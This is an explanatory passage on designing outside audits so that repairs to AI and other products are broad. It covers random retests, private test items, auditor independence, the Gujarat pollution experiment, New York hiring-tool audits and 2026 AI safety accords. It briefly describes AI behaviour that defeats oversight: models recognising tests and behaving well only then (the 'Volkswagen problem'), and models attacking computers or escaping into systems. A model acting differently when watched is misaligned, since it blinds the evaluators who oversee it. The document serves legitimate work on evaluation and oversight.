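Small changes in the score will mean little. If all 100 scenarios count equally, a model that always attempts an attack in one and never in the others will score 1%, so one scenario could account for the whole difference between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Even if the score falls a lot, AISI would need to run the old and new versions on scenarios the developer had not seen to tell whether the fix works outside the published test.

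## How should outside evaluation be designed so that repairs are broad?

An auditor who wants a broad repair can publish one clear fault, then retest the product on other kinds of cases, chosen at random so the company can't predict them. Publishing a single fault keeps the audit cheap and easy to act on, and the random retest gives the company a reason to look beyond that fault. Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. In an experiment on polluting factories in India, auditors reported far more honestly under new rules that stopped the factories from choosing or paying them. Nobody has run a similar experiment on AI audits, so the evidence for most design choices is indirect.

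### What narrow audits do well

Gender Shades tested a single task on 1,270 portraits. Its main result was short enough for a headline, and each company could tell which of its teams had to act. An audit that reports 50 error rates is harder to use, because readers have to decide which ones matter and some of the high ones will be flukes. Even if a product served 50 groups equally well, comparing each group with the average at the usual 95% level would flag two or three by chance.

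Auditing more groups also costs more money. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a group's error rate from 30% to 15%, an auditor needs about 120 photographs of that group in each audit. Covering 50 groups takes about 6,000 photographs per audit, and someone has to check the right answer for each one.

A narrow audit is also sensible when one fault is much more dangerous than the rest. If a model attacks strangers' computers, its developer should deal with that first. But a company that expects the auditor to repeat the same test at the follow-up can get all of the good publicity by repairing only what that test covers.

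### Drawing the retest at random

Suppose an auditor lists 50 slices, such as women over 60 in dim light, and the company repairs 10 of them. If the auditor then draws two slices at random, the chance that the company had repaired both is:

10/50 × 9/49 = 3.7%

With five draws, the chance that it had repaired all five is:

10/50 × 9/49 × 8/48 × 7/47 × 6/46 = 0.01%

Even a small retest would therefore almost certainly show that this repair is narrow. A company that has repaired most of the list is harder to catch. The table shows the chance that the auditor draws only repaired slices.

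| Slices repaired, out of 50 | 2 draws | 5 draws | 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 0.01% | almost 0 |
| 25 | 24% | 2.5% | 0.03% |
| 40 | 64% | 31% | 8% |
| 45 | 81% | 58% | 31% |

These figures assume that the draw is random, that the company made its repairs without knowing which slices would be drawn, and that the test always distinguishes repaired slices from unrepaired ones. Real tests are sometimes wrong, and if an unrepaired slice has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a company that repaired 10 slices passes two draws 7.6% of the time and five draws 0.12% of the time. The calculation also leaves out any slices missing from the list.

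The auditor can also estimate the transfer ratio for the whole list by dividing the average gain on the slices drawn by the gain on the published slice. Five slices are too few for a good estimate. If the company repaired 10 of the 50 slices, there is a 31% chance that the five drawn include none of them, in which case the ratio would appear to be zero.

Even if a retest exposes narrow repairs, broad ones may still not be worthwhile for the company. Suppose each failed slice does the same damage to the company's reputation, and each slice needs a separate repair. With two draws, the auditor has a 4% chance of picking any given slice, so repairing it is worthwhile only if the damage from a failure would be more than 25 times the cost of the repair. With five draws, the threshold falls to 10 times. Broad repair is more worthwhile if one repair fixes a cause that many slices share.

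A retest can influence the repair only if the auditor announces it beforehand. The auditor can show the company what good performance would include by publishing the list of 50 slices and keeping secret only which ones will be drawn for the retest. The company may then ignore everything outside the list, so the auditor should also keep a few unlisted slices in reserve.

The retest of an AI model has to be hard for the company to predict and for the model to recognise as a test. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in a conversation published by Lawfare, discussed the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Testing through ordinary customer accounts, with requests copied from real use, should make the test harder to recognise. But a company may close such accounts, and they don't let the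 auditor see the model's internal workings. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbours", legal protection for good-faith testers who follow established practice.

### Private items and public faults

A company can train on test items once an auditor publishes them. Keeping the items private prevents this, but repairs can still be narrow, as Neurotechnology's improvement on NIST's private photographs showed.

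Private items are also expensive because they need regular replacement, like the unfamiliar questions in New York's school tests. Each test run on a developer's computers may leak them. Another drawback is that nobody outside the audit can check them for mistakes.

One compromise is for the auditor to publish the fault but withhold most of the test items. The auditor names the company and the affected group, gives the error rate and the scoring rule, and shows a few examples. The company then has to collect its own examples to find the cause, and these may cover a wider range of cases than the auditor's. After the retest, the auditor can retire the items and publish them for others to check.

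A detailed description of a test set can reveal almost as much as publishing the test items. The Gender Shades paper listed the parliaments its portraits came from, so IBM's researchers could collect similar ones. An auditor who plans a retest should take the new items from a source that the first report didn't mention.

Some evaluators report the faults they find only to the company. According to Brundage and colleagues, British and American government testers found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. Such early repairs can protect users better than publicizing a fault after release. But when a fault stays private, other researchers can't retest for it, and the company faces no public embarrassment if the repair turns out to be narrow.

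### A second team and a fair comparison

The original auditors can repeat their test exactly, but they may leave out the same things again. Megvii's repair looked nearly as good as Microsoft's until a different team tested it on the Chicago studio portraits.

A new team can also make results harder to compare, as happened when the two celebrity audits apparently scored age estimates differently. Teams can avoid this by agreeing on scoring rules while still choosing their faces and conditions separately.

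Aslam and colleagues recommend keeping the same group definitions through the audit, repair and retest. This shows whether the groups with the worst results improved and whether new gaps opened elsewhere. But a developer that knows the definitions can tune its product to them. A retest could therefore use the old groups to compare results before and after the repair, and new, randomly chosen groups to measure how broadly the system improved.

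For the new slices, the auditor also needs the old version of the product, as AISI had with Mythos 5. Developers could agree to keep old versions available to auditors for a year or two, though this would take some computing power.

Comparison companies are harder to arrange. An auditor could test ten companies, name five chosen at random, and retest all ten before naming the others. The random choice would prevent the auditor from naming only the worst scorers, which are the most likely to improve by chance. But the auditor would be withholding known faults in five products while people kept using them. That would be wrong for a serious fault, though a delay of a few months might be acceptable for a mild one.

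There are too few frontier developers to compare two groups of five, but an auditor who finds several mild faults in one model could publish a random half of them and compare the two halves later. This tests whether publication leads to repairs, because general progress should affect both halves about equally. If the unpublished half also improves, the auditor can't easily tell a broad repair from general progress.

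### Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

All of these designs depend on an auditor who reports what the tests found. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. The factories chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed this arrangement. Under the old arrangement, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, and some auditors probably reported readings they had not taken.

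The experiment covered 473 plants around two large cities. For a random half of them, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

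Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles such as soot, but the engineers found that only 41% did. Auditors put 73% of their particle readings just below the limit, where the engineers found only 19%. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. A change of auditors can't explain the improvement, because audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules.

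About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The drop in air pollution was smaller and could be due to chance, as could the rise of less than three percentage points in the share of readings within the legal limit.

Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report. Plants apparently repaired what the regulator was likely to punish. The experiment is good evidence that honest audits lead to real repairs, but the final survey measured the same pollutants as the audits, so it can't show whether plants also reduced pollutants that the audits didn't cover.

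Duflo and colleagues made all four changes together, so they could not measure each one's effect separately. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this change mattered by itself, although the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe, and without random assignment, a plant could still look for a lenient auditor.

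The regulator's power was probably essential. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. An honest AI auditor with no regulator behind it would have to rely on publicity or customers to have a similar effect. Pollution is also easier to audit than a model's behaviour. Two engineers' measurements of the same chimney a few days apart should roughly agree, but teams testing a model may disagree about what counts as dangerous behaviour.

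AI companies could still copy much of the design. They could pay into a common fund, an independent body could assign the auditors, and a second team could redo a random fifth of the work. The fees in Gujarat were nearly double what plants had been paying, so honest audits would probably cost more. Purely random assignment could send a team with no biologists to assess biological risks, so the body would have to draw from auditors qualified for each job.

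Brundage and colleagues propose milder protections for frontier AI: standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before staff can move between a company and its auditor. They also want an official body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that has supervised American accounting firms since 2002. Companies under that system still choose and pay their accountants. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform enacted in any industry that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

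### When a law fixes what auditors measure

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent audit every year and publish a summary. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024.

Local Law 144 prescribes the main measure, the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a much lower ratio and still comply.

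For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers choose their own cutoffs, which often differ from the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit reports a ratio of 1, meaning the two groups did equally well. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 14 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43. A company that worked only on its audit results would have no reason to notice this gap.

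Auditors seldom went beyond what the law required. Nearly all reported only on sex and race, although employers have also long discriminated by age, disability and pregnancy. The law lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and results for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders were often missing.

The data were sometimes poor as well. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Employers could rely on data pooled from many companies, so an audit might include none of the employer's own applicants. Auditors could use test data if there were too few real applicants, and at least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator.

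It is unclear whether these audits led to any repairs. Gerchick and colleagues found audit reports from both years for only 13 of the 25 cases they had for 2023. Employers or auditors sometimes replaced the earlier report with the new one at the same web address. Without version numbers, readers often couldn't tell whether the tool had changed or only the applicants had.

These weaknesses may have causes other than the fixed measure. Employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law applies to them, and the researchers knew of no case in which the city had enforced it. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, and a better measure would have made little difference to employers that published nothing.

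A fixed measure also has advantages. It lets readers compare results across companies and years, and it stops auditors from choosing whichever statistic looks best. One auditor in the sample decided for itself whether tools "passed", and the researchers found no published audit in which it failed a tool. A future law could require a few standard measures and leave the rest to the auditor or a random draw. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities at every possible cutoff. They also want a public archive that keeps old reports, which would make follow-up audits much easier.

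### Looking at how the company made the repair

Auditors with access to a company's records could learn things that no test of the product would show. Training records might reveal whether engineers collected varied new data or only examples resembling the published test, and the dates in those records would show whether the work began before the audit. Auditors could then predict which other slices the repair should have helped and test a few of them.

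Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier AI to examine the whole organisation, including the models it uses only internally, its security and how it makes safety decisions. They define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues equate the first level with the best current practice, recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and say the top two are not yet feasible. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing.

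Private access can change an auditor's conclusions, as it did when METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report. But readers then have to trust the auditor, because the company will want to keep much of the evidence secret. This kind of audit also takes longer and needs more expert staff. A company can follow a well-documented procedure and still release a faulty model, so process review should only supplement testing.

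Audit findings can also go out of date within days, because developers often change their models. The proposal would attach conditions to each finding and cancel the finding when those conditions no longer hold. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review. This would mean retesting a published fault on each major new version, since later training could undo or extend a repair.

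### What companies and governments have agreed to

In January, Fortune (2026) reported that nobody was forcing AI companies to carry out these evaluations or to report them to any particular standard. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it calls for four layers of protection: internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

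*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates the companies agreed on in December. SpaceX is now listed in place of xAI.

| What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
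| Minimum in-house standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

Each company hires its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. The minimum standards are due a month after the hiring deadline, so a company may choose its auditor before it has settled what the auditor will check. There is no deadline for completing the audit.

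The auditor's job is also loosely defined. The September accord calls for an assessment of whether the company's controls work, while the White House statement in December, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could cover tests of the models themselves. The accord makes the internal team and the board committee responsible for ensuring that the company fixes problems. An outside auditor could retest the repairs as part of assessing the controls, but the accord doesn't specifically call for this.

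The accord has some breadth, since it covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways, and it applies during training as well as after release. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could still include random retests or a shared fund for auditors. But the accord, which President Trump called morally binding, creates no legal requirements, so it gives no one a power like the Gujarat regulator's to cut off a factory's electricity.

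In a June executive order, the US government also asked for a month with advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month may be enough to find faults, but it leaves little time for the developer to make a broad repair and for testers to check it on new slices.

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, and to include tests that try to provoke bad behaviour. Companies may do this testing themselves. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act agree to use independent outside evaluators as well, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

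The Act also lets the European Commission demand access to a model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules. This comes closer to the Gujarat design, because the regulator can choose the evaluator and act on the result. The Act doesn't require random slices or a retest after a repair, but the Commission could ask its experts for both.
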